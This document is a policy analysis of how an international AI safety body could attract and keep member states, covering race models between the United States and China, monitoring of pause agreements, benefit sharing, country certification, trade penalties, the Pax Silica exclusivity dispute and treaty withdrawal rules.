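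The model also treats a state as a single decision-maker that can take the measure once it chooses to. In practice, private companies develop most frontier models and compete with each other inside the same country. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models such a race, in which the first laboratory to deploy pays a fixed cost I and the follower receives a share S of the prize. The chance of a safe outcome, π, rises with the time spent on safety research. Going first beats following once the prize is worth more than I/((1 − 2S)π). If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the threshold is twice what it would be if the follower got nothing, and with equal shares there is no advantage in going first. The paper adds that having few laboratories makes violations easier to see but does not remove the cost of arranging and checking each deal.

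A government that joins an AI body therefore takes on a dispute with its own companies, which have money and can lobby. It may also weigh that dispute differently from the country as a whole, because its leaders face elections long before most of the safety benefits arrive.

### When staying out means racing

In Barrett's model, a state that stays out benefits from the members' restraint without restraining itself. A frontier AI state that stays out may instead provoke its rival into racing, which would harm it. Restraint also harms it if the rival does not reciprocate.

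*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models this choice. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In the model, pausing slows a state down but makes its system completely safe, and one of the two still eventually wins. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both, a figure the paper bases on expert surveys. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C.

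The result depends on how large each government believes C to be. Two thresholds follow from the paper's formulas for equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race, with technological uncertainty at its low setting:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause, so a joint race and a joint pause are both stable.
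- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A safety body would be most useful in the middle range, where it would mainly need to assure each government that the other will pause, and would not need to offer a club benefit. Below 1.6, this assurance is not enough, because each government would race even if it knew the other was pausing.

A large lead changes which state needs persuading. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states behaved alike, and C is 2. The leader then pauses even though the laggard races, since it would still win about two-thirds of the time. The laggard races because it has no other realistic chance of winning. On these numbers, the body would need to attract the laggard. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes instead that an agreement would preserve the present balance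 of power. A leader that expected to pull further ahead would then be giving up more than its rival, and the laggard might have to offer concessions. Which state needs persuading therefore depends on whether the leader expects to keep its advantage under the agreement.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would do serious harm. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. The polls show public concern, but the American and British governments later removed "safety" from their institutes' names, so the evidence about governments is less clear. The model has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a pause harder to sustain.

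Barrett's assumption that members keep their promises is also doubtful when cheating could bring a strategic advantage. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a voluntary pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If monitoring detects the secret programme in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0.

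Monitoring needs only a 32 per cent chance of timely detection to remove the incentive to cheat, because the cheater's expected payoff then falls to 2.5, the same as for compliance. At the start of the pause, monitoring at this level reduces each country's payoff from the agreement by about 0.86, to 1.64. This is still more than they would get from the race, so both countries are willing to join. But a secret programme would still succeed about two-thirds of the time, which a cautious government might not accept.

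The agreement becomes less worthwhile as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme could catch up with the frozen frontier in 12 months at the start but in only 5.7 months two years later. Detection has to become faster and therefore more expensive. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would join at all. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

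Gan chose these payoffs for illustration. Even when cooperation is possible, both states racing is also a stable outcome. Still, the model suggests that members without frontier developers could help by paying half of the monitoring bill. The two frontier states would then face the cheaper version of the agreement, which could last about a year longer.

### The least careful developer

In the model so far, each state's effort adds to a total, as cuts in emissions do. Safety from advanced AI may instead be a weakest-link good, which depends on the smallest contribution. Caparrós and Finus give the example of dykes, where the lowest one determines whether everybody gets flooded. Similarly, if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, everybody's safety would depend on the least careful frontier developer.

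In a strict version of this case, all twenty states get a benefit of 40 if both frontier states act, and nothing if only one does. Acting costs each frontier state 7. A body with nineteen members that lacks one frontier state then provides no protection. In the original model, nineteen members would still have produced a benefit of 38.

Free-riding also disappears, because a frontier state that stays out loses the whole 40. The other frontier state's threat to stop acting is believable without any special clause, since by continuing alone it would be giving up 7 for nothing. The remaining problem is trust, as in the middle range of Roussel and colleagues' model. Each frontier state will act only if it is confident that the other will too.

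This favourable result depends on the two frontier states being alike. Caparrós and Finus find that cooperation fails between unequal states unless they can make payments to one another, because the least interested state holds everyone back. If restraint would cost one of the frontier states 50, it would lose 10 by joining and would stay out. The eighteen ordinary states could turn this loss into a gain of 8 by paying it 1 each, although each of them would prefer the others to pay. Caparrós and Finus find that, with suitable payments, even an agreement among all states can be stable.

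AI risk probably lies between the summed and the weakest-link cases. In the table below, a careful frontier state has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance for a careless one varies. The figures are invented, and the two states' accidents are independent.

| Chance that a careless state causes a catastrophe | Total risk if neither is careful | If one is careful | If both are careful | Share of the possible reduction achieved by one |
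|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 2.0% | 48% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 50.5% | 2.0% | 34% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 90.1% | 2.0% | 9% |

A body with one of the two frontier states achieves almost half of what is possible if carelessness is only moderately dangerous, but very little if carelessness almost guarantees a catastrophe. People who disagree about whether a body without China or the United States is worth having may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the technology is. The table is also too optimistic if developers or investors respond to restrictions by moving to the country that stayed out.

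Safety research is closer to a summed good, since each useful result adds to what everyone knows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came from a meeting of scientists from several regions, argues that countries and companies benefit from sharing certain safety research even when they see each other as competitors. It lists verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations among the promising areas. A body without a frontier state can still do this work, and free-riding matters less because its members become safer if the absent state uses their results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) argues that somebody should pay for safety research even though some states and firms may free-ride on it. It adds that the research might not reach the developers who need it. The research's owners may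 keep it secret because it would reveal how to build more capable models, and a developer in a hurry may lack the time or skill to adapt it to a different system.

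## Benefits for members and costs for outsiders

In the worked model, a reluctant state stays in only if the club benefit is worth at least the net cost of the safety measure. The main candidate benefits for AI are below.

| Inducement | Who supplies it | Can members deny it to outsiders? | States it is most likely to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to advanced models | American and Chinese developers, if their governments allow it | Yes, unless the model is free to download | States without frontier developers |
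| Computing power | Chip exporters and owners of data centres | Yes | States trying to build an AI industry, and China for the best chips |
| Shared evaluations | Institutes that can test models | Methods yes, conclusions hardly | Middle-sized states with an institute |
| Incident reports | Any government or developer | Yes, but at a risk to members | All states |
| Training and funds | Rich members and China | Yes | Poorer states |
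| A voice in standards | The body's own members | Yes, though outsiders may still have to follow the standards | States whose companies sell AI abroad |
| Market access | Members with large markets | Yes, if they can trace where AI comes from | Frontier states and other exporters |
| Reputation | Other governments, investors and the public | Nobody controls it fully | States that need investors or allies |

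### Models, computing power and warnings

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off another country's users almost at once, so its government can reserve access for friendly states and withdraw it later. At their June 2026 summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). Such access attracts fewer states if they can download a similar model free, as they can with the open-weight models that many Chinese developers publish. But Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Reuters, carried by CNA). If it imposes them, China could also offer access as a reward.

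Computing power is harder to take back. The owner of a data centre can stop renting it to a foreign government, but a country that has already imported chips can keep using them for years.

Shared evaluations matter most to a government that has its own testing institute but too few staff to examine every new model. A state that only wants to know which models to avoid gains little by joining, because member institutes can hardly withhold the news that a model is dangerous, even though they can keep their methods private.

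Withholding incident reports from outsiders could harm members. If attackers have used a model to break into a common type of software, they can take over computers in a country that received no warning and attack members from there. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl accident, requires a government to notify every state that an accident may physically affect. An AI body could similarly warn every state but give members the technical details sooner.

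Training costs little to provide, and the organisers decide who gets a place. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional and political groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Spread across the more than 130 developing countries in the UN's G77 group, the course places amount to seven or eight a year for each country. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative* describes the American equivalent, the Foundry School, a programme with Stanford University for engineers and entrepreneurs from an American-led coalition. Because both powers offer training, a poorer state can get it without accepting any safety duties.

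### What could attract a frontier state

The United States and China don't need training, and they already have powerful models of their own and a voice in standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Offering more of the benefits that attract Kenya or Kazakhstan would therefore do little to bring in the United States or China.

Each frontier state has more to gain from the other's restraint and a reliable way to verify it. A body could provide inspectors whom both governments trust more than each other's intelligence services. It could also pass on incident reports that a government would not send directly to its rival.

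China also wants the advanced chips that Washington restricts, and the United States wants a secure supply of the critical minerals that China dominates. But each government treats its control of these goods as a strategic advantage, and the two countries could trade them in a bilateral deal without creating an international body.

Other states can mainly offer access to their markets. If the European Union, Japan, India and Brazil accepted one set of safety tests, an American or Chinese developer could test a model once and sell it in all four. Developers might then press their own governments to join. This would help most with duties that cost developers little, since halting development would cost them far more than repeating tests for each market.

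### Benefit sharing and its risks

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of benefit that states with advanced AI could share: resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and part of the money made from AI. Sharing could help poorer countries develop, give them more control over their own technology, and help the supplier win diplomatic partners. A safety body would use sharing to win partners, as a reward for accepting common rules.

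Sharing may also spread the ability to do harm. Money carries the least risk, although a government could spend it on chips. If recipients use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts, but users sometimes get around the safeguards. Computing power lets the recipient train its own models, and enough of it could create another frontier developer. Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is irreversible because the recipient can copy them.

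Governments that want technological independence tend to want the riskier benefits. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan objected to any country being "only a consumer" of AI, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. With access to a foreign company's servers, Kazakhstan would still be a consumer, and the supplier could cut it off.

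Nuclear power offers some evidence about the risk. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) was more reassuring, partly because such programmes attract outside scrutiny and leave countries more exposed to sanctions. AI is harder to monitor because a user can switch the same model from biology lessons to weapons research without changing any equipment.

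A body could start by offering members money, training and supervised access to models, and offer computing power only where inspectors could check how the recipient used it. It should not offer the weights of the most dangerous models.

### Certifying countries

Members can also put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an international organisation certifies countries and each country regulates its own companies.

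The organisation would set minimum standards for how countries oversee civilian AI and examine whether each country's laws and regulators met them. Certified countries would agree to refuse imports that contained AI from uncertified countries or relied on it in their supply chains. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other specialised inputs to uncertified countries. The organisation would not need the power to punish anyone, because national customs officers and regulators would enforce its decisions.

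In civil aviation, governments already restrict airlines from countries whose regulators fall short of international safety standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the standards and audits countries, but governments decide which foreign airlines may land. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether another country's regulator meets the standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's did not, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023, when Mexico regained the top rating after changing its laws and retraining its inspectors.

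An import ban and an export ban would put pressure on different countries. An import ban would not hurt a country that sells no AI, but an export ban could if it depends heavily on foreign chips. A frontier state can do without many imports, but its companies want foreign customers. Certification is therefore one of the few proposals that could influence both groups, provided the members include important buyers and suppliers.

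The system would be harder to enforce for AI than for aviation. Airport officials can see where an aircraft comes from, but customs officers can't tell which AI model helped to design a washing machine. Officials also couldn't easily stop people from downloading an uncertified model. Large cloud services and business software would be easier to cover, because the seller is known and could lose its licence. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could pass every civilian test while running a dangerous military programme.

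### The Montreal Protocol's trade measures

The best-known evidence for penalties comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Starting in 1990, its parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from outsiders. From 1993, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to outsiders and importing outsiders' products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A government that met the treaty's limits without joining could ask the parties for an exemption.

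Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods and made some of the ozone-depleting chemicals itself, did not join until 1992. Taiwan could not become a party, but it adopted the protocol's controls anyway, partly to protect its exports. Both cases suggest that trade measures changed what governments did, although the parties rarely had to apply them because few countries stayed outside.

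But the parties were also offering money. China and India held out until 1990, when rich countries agreed to create a fund to help poorer ones change technology. The fund was to have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Nobody can say how many states the trade measures would have brought in without the money.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The treaty could take effect only when countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the largest users had to join before the penalties began. The United States wanted limits even if some other countries refused, because it expected the benefits of fewer skin cancers to exceed the cost, and its chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. An American government that believed it was winning an AI race would have no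 comparable reason to accept limits on its leading companies.

The parties also considered banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They concluded in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' import ban would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

### Nordhaus's climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) tested a simpler penalty in a computer model of 15 world regions. Club members had to keep their domestic carbon price at or above a common target, and they charged the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-member regions. Nordhaus tried target prices of 12.50, 25, 50 and 100 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

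No club lasted without a tariff. At the two lowest carbon prices, tariffs of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all regions. At 50 dollars, a tariff of about 5 per cent achieved most of the possible benefit. At 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff did not produce broad participation.

Regions joined when the tariff would cost them more than the extra emissions cuts. Those cuts become more expensive as the target rises, but the cost of a given tariff stays the same. Small tariffs also benefit the members that impose them, because foreign sellers absorb part of the cost. This makes the threat to impose them more credible than one that would hurt both sides.

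The simulations, like the Montreal Protocol, support using penalties when the obligations are modest. An AI body that required companies to test models and report accidents might resemble the 25-dollar club. One that asked a frontier state to stop training more powerful models would be at least as demanding as the 100-dollar club, and possibly much more so. Nordhaus's plan also requires changing trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and the two largest economies would be unlikely to accept that change if the tariffs targeted them.

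### When the frontier states are outside

By a rough calculation, a moderate tariff would cost the United States little. Its exports of goods are worth about 7 per cent of its national income. If every other country charged 5 per cent on them and American sellers absorbed all of it, the United States would lose about a third of 1 per cent of its national income. China exports more relative to its economy and would lose nearly 1 per cent. Either government might accept so small a loss to keep its lead in AI.

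The outsiders would also control much of what the members needed. The United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to expert estimates cited in *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) by Azattyq Asia, the Central Asian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Members that refused American and Chinese AI would lose most of the leading products. They could hurt the United States and China more by withholding Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips, but the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on American technology and military support.

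Members could realistically face retaliation. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. A small country facing such penalties for its membership might leave the body.

If only one frontier state stayed out, the penalty would be more credible because members could offer the other frontier state's models and chips as a replacement. But the absent state would probably see the body as an alliance against it and might respond by developing AI faster. If neither frontier state joined, penalties would be better suited to small, specific demands, such as safety tests before a model goes on sale in members' markets. The EU can already require such tests of foreign companies without their governments' consent.

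### The dispute over Pax Silica

A frontier state can also use benefits to keep countries out of a rival organisation. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its founding declaration is not binding, and its stated aims include joint projects, investment and export controls. It is not a safety body, and its stated aims do not include testing models or limiting what developers do.

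Outlook India reports that 35 countries and regions signed a separate AI Opportunity statement at the coalition's second summit in June 2026. The signatories wanted an approach to AI that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. Signing the statement therefore does nothing to prepare a country for safety duties, and may make its government less willing to accept them.

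Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and signed the statement on 25 June. It hoped for investment, access to technology and factories that would process its minerals at home, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later it also signed the agreement to create WAICO.

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The draft described Pax Silica as a commitment that a country could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". In effect, Washington was proposing an exclusivity rule after members had joined.

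The official argued that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while signing up to a rival vision designed by China. Washington also hoped to deprive China of resources for the AI race, CNA reported. Pax Silica is also supposed to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from outsiders, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), and a country working closely with both powers could become a way around those protections. The Trump administration objects to global AI bodies more generally. In February its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

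China's embassy in Washington told the United States to stop sowing discord and politicising trade and technology. It argued that forcing countries to choose would hold back AI everywhere. Li Yong, a trade specialist, warned in a Global Times interview of separate standards and markets on either side of a "digital curtain". China has an interest in this argument, since dual membership helps WAICO attract countries that also want American technology. But separate standards would make it harder for safety institutes to compare results.

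Azattyq Asia reported on 7 September that Washington had not yet sent the letter. No later public report shows that Washington sent it, although it could have done so privately. Azattyq Asia also cited a report on the news site Cronos.Asia that Paul Kapur, the senior American diplomat for the region, had raised Kazakhstan's dual membership during a visit in late August.

Kazakhstan stayed in both WAICO and Pax Silica. Its officials did not comment publicly on the conflict, but on 18 August its academy of sciences agreed with China's to build a joint AI research platform, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Tokayev then praised WAICO in an interview with the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In late October Kazakhstan was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in WAICO, according to RUSI. It is not among the countries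 known to have ratified the WAICO agreement, so it could still delay ratification to satisfy Washington without formally leaving either group.

Washington's threat was weak against Kazakhstan because expelling it from a coalition for secure supplies would have hurt the coalition too. The Times of Central Asia reported that Kazakhstan mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. The draft may have been aimed more at the other 34 recipients, none of which is known to have joined WAICO since. But many of them, including Japan and Australia, are close American allies with little reason to join, so their staying out does not show that the threat worked.

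Neighbouring Uzbekistan, which has signed only the WAICO agreement, wants the same freedom. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, praised American chips and models but pointed out that Chinese open-source models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he added, according to Eurasianet.

A safety body would lose more from an exclusivity rule than a supply-chain coalition would, because it needs to hear about accidents from as many countries as possible, including allies of its members' rivals. If members are worried about leaks, they can put conditions on particular benefits. For example, they could supply chips only to data centres that keep out unauthorised users, while still letting the host country attend any organisation's meetings and receive its warnings.

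### Rating countries to discourage withdrawal

Reputation could also give a state a reason to stay. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes continuous ratings of how well countries take part in global AI governance and comply with its rules. The ratings would affect a country's international reputation, and one purpose is to "curb arbitrary withdrawal behaviors". The project's leaders were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also worked on the certification proposal.

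The report does not explain who would choose the raters, how they would calculate a score, or what would happen after a low one. It cites the World Trade Organization's regular reviews of members' trade policies as a model, but WTO members agreed not to use those reviews to enforce obligations. The reviews help by making policies more visible, but governments can ignore the criticism.

Ratings have had larger effects when investors and banks acted on them. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper, estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national income. The United Arab Emirates went on the list in 2022, tightened its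 controls and came off two years later. The task force has never listed the United States, although its 2016 assessment found serious gaps in American rules for identifying who owns companies.

Powerful states may also try to improve their scores by pressuring the raters. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* rankings in 2021 after an investigation found that senior staff had pushed for changes that raised China's position. An AI rating would need independent raters, published methods and a budget that no single government could cut. The US government would probably still dismiss a system that began with a Chinese-based organisation, particularly as the report criticises export controls and exclusive "small cliques".

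Ratings could discourage countries from joining. If only members received scores, a government could avoid a bad one by staying out, and a member that expected a downgrade would have a reason to leave. To prevent this, the raters would have to cover every country with significant AI activity, as the money-laundering task force does for finance. They should also rate safety separately from attendance, or a government could earn a good score by going to every meeting while its developers took serious risks.

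A credible rating might be enough to make withdrawal costly for a smaller country that needs foreign investment. The rating would probably matter to a frontier state only if large customers, insurers or other governments used it when deciding whose AI to buy.

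## How states leave, and what exit rules can change

Ratings and trade penalties can make a government reluctant to leave a body. The founding treaty determines whether it may leave, how long it must wait and what it still owes. If the treaty has no exit clause, the general law of treaties applies.

### What treaty law allows

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw by following the procedure in the treaty, or at any time if all the parties consent.

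Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties with no withdrawal procedure. A state can leave such a treaty only if it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes this rule as an uneasy compromise between lawyers on the UN's International Law Commission. Gerald Fitzmaurice thought that these treaties should normally last until all their parties ended them. Humphrey Waldock wanted states to be free to leave some kinds, including the founding treaties of international organisations, but not others, such as disarmament treaties. A state could probably leave an AI safety body that trains officials, but if the body's treaty banned the training of powerful models, other parties could argue that it was a form of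 disarmament and that states could not leave it.

If WAICO's agreement turns out to have no terms for leaving, its members will have to rely on Article 56. Governments that have signed but not ratified have an easier way out, because they can announce that they will not become parties. The United States did this in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

A departing state must keep obeying the treaty until its notice period ends, and it can cancel the notice at any time before then. Article 70 releases the state from future duties but not from existing obligations, such as unpaid dues. The state also remains responsible for earlier breaches. Helfer argues that these rules discourage governments from leaving in order to break a promise the next day.

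A government might claim that progress in AI had changed the situation so much that the treaty no longer bound it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, their consent depended on the old circumstances, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. States would join an AI body largely because they expected rapid change, so they would find it hard to argue that they had not foreseen it.

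These rules bind the two frontier states differently. China is a party to the Vienna Convention, while the United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. The US government accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but Helfer notes that whether the exit rules are customary law is unsettled.

### Four treaties compared

| Treaty | Conditions for leaving | When the exit takes effect | Money owed |
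|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The state decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests" | Three months after notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council | No rule |
| Paris Agreement on climate | The agreement has been in force for the state for three years | One year after notice | No rule |
| UNESCO constitution | None | 31 December of the year after notice | Existing debts remain |
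| World Health Organization (WHO) constitution | No exit clause, but the United States reserved a right to leave in 1948 | For the United States, one year after notice | The United States must pay in full for the current financial year |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a withdrawing state to give a reason, but the state itself judges whether the reason is good enough. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day, which other parties disputed. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by requiring a state that cancels or suspends its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

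The Paris Agreement's three-year waiting period delayed the first American exit. President Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, but the United States could not leave until November 2020. It rejoined in February 2021. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the waiting period had expired and the exit took only one year. A waiting period of this kind protects an agreement only while it is new.

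UNESCO's withdrawal rule gives the organisation one to two years to adjust, depending on when in the year notice arrives. The United States announced its latest withdrawal in July 2025 and is due to leave on 31 December 2026.

The WHO's founding treaty has no exit clause, so Congress reserved a right to withdraw when it approved American membership in 1948. The World Health Assembly, the organisation's plenary, accepted the reservation. Under the later Vienna Convention, a reservation to an organisation's founding treaty normally needs the approval of that organisation's competent organ. The United States used its reservation to leave on 22 January 2026, with about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. It still legally owes the money, but the WHO has no practical way to collect it. Argentina, which also gave notice in 2025, had no reservation and has to rely on an implied right to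 leave.

The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left around 1950 anyway. They returned within a few years, accepted the organisation's description of their absence as temporary, and paid part of the dues they had missed. Helfer (2005) concludes from such cases in *Exiting Treaties* that states will leave if the pressure is strong enough, and that forbidding exit may not be the best way to promote cooperation.

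Formal withdrawal is uncommon but not extremely rare. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, all from 191 of the 5,416 treaties in the study.

### Disengagement

A member can also stop taking part without leaving. Disengagement needs no notice, and a later government can easily reverse it.

Withholding dues is the most measurable way for a state to disengage without formally withdrawing. The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, after the organisation admitted Palestine, and lost its vote in 2013. It did not give notice of withdrawal until 2017. Many organisations suspend the votes of members that do not pay, but this puts little pressure on a government that no longer cares about its vote.

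A member's boycott can paralyse a body or free it to act, depending largely on whether the remaining members can and will decide without the absent state. In 1965, France stayed away from the council of the European Economic Community for about seven months, returning after the other five members accepted, in effect, that a state could block decisions affecting its very important interests. But when the Soviet Union boycotted the UN Security Council in 1950, the other members used its absence to authorise the defence of South Korea.

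The only way to leave an informal network is to disengage. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements that states make under international law, so its withdrawal rules in Articles 54 and 56 do not apply to the network of AI institutes, and an institute can leave without giving notice. If a government instead changes its institute's purpose, the institute remains a member but may stop doing the work that made it useful to the network.

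*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) praised the AI summits for meeting regularly without a formal framework. But without one, a government can refuse to sign a summit statement and still attend the next meeting without consequence.

### The United States and AI bodies

The Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international organisations, none of them devoted mainly to AI. Most AI bodies have no formal membership to end, so it has expressed its opposition in other ways.

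About sixty countries, including China, signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The British government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Neither country has signed it since, but both endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

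American objections to the UN's work are more basic. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The following February the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the scientific panel's forty experts, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to giving authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Two Americans sit on the panel despite the US vote, because its members serve as individuals.

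The UN's Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The United States can attend as a UN member or stay away. Its absence would probably matter more in New York than it would have in Geneva, because the next co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas.

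The United States has not announced that it is leaving the institutes' network, but it has changed the agency that represents it there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". His department told the new centre to represent American interests abroad and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In October 2026, the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and planned to move three of its officials to the White House.

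The American centre's new name is weak evidence of disengagement, since Britain also renamed its institute and still coordinates the network. The centre has continued to test models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its change of mission matters more, because an agency that must protect American companies from foreign rules can share testing methods with other institutes but is unlikely to help them agree on limits.

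The administration objects mainly to international authority over American companies, and much less to technical testing or direct talks such as its new AI dialogue with China. An easy exit would partly answer this objection, because Washington could leave a body whose decisions it disliked. But it would not persuade an administration that thinks such a body should not exist.

### The main trade-off

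Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. Governments cannot know how a treaty will turn out, so more of them will join if they can leave later, and they may also accept deeper commitments. But after they join, the clause weakens everyone's promises, because a member that fears its partners may leave has less reason to pass burdensome laws or restrict its own companies.

This insurance is most useful to states that other members can outvote. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans model an organisation in which a core can adopt policies that help itself and harm weaker members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original policies are worth 6 to an ordinary member. Leaving lawfully would be worth 1, and leaving unlawfully would be worth −3, because sanctions and lost reputation would subtract another 4.

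- If the member has neither a veto nor a right to leave, the core can take 9 from it. That leaves it with −3, no better or worse than leaving unlawfully. A government that foresees this will not join.
- If the member may leave lawfully, the core can take only 5 before it would do better outside. The member keeps 1, so it joins.
- If the member has a veto, it keeps all 6. The core would rather offer the exit right, which lets it gain 5.

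The rules of real organisations fit this pattern. In a dataset of 264 organisations, 41 per cent of those that decide unanimously have withdrawal clauses, compared with 57 per cent of those with majority voting and 77 per cent of those with weighted voting. Daßler and colleagues do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders choose both at the same time.

By this logic, ordinary members would especially need an exit right under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, because only the United States and China would govern. But the treaty is meant to halt dangerous training everywhere, and any member that left could start hosting such training. A powerful state may also want an exit clause if others can outvote it, as they can outvote China in WAICO's Council.

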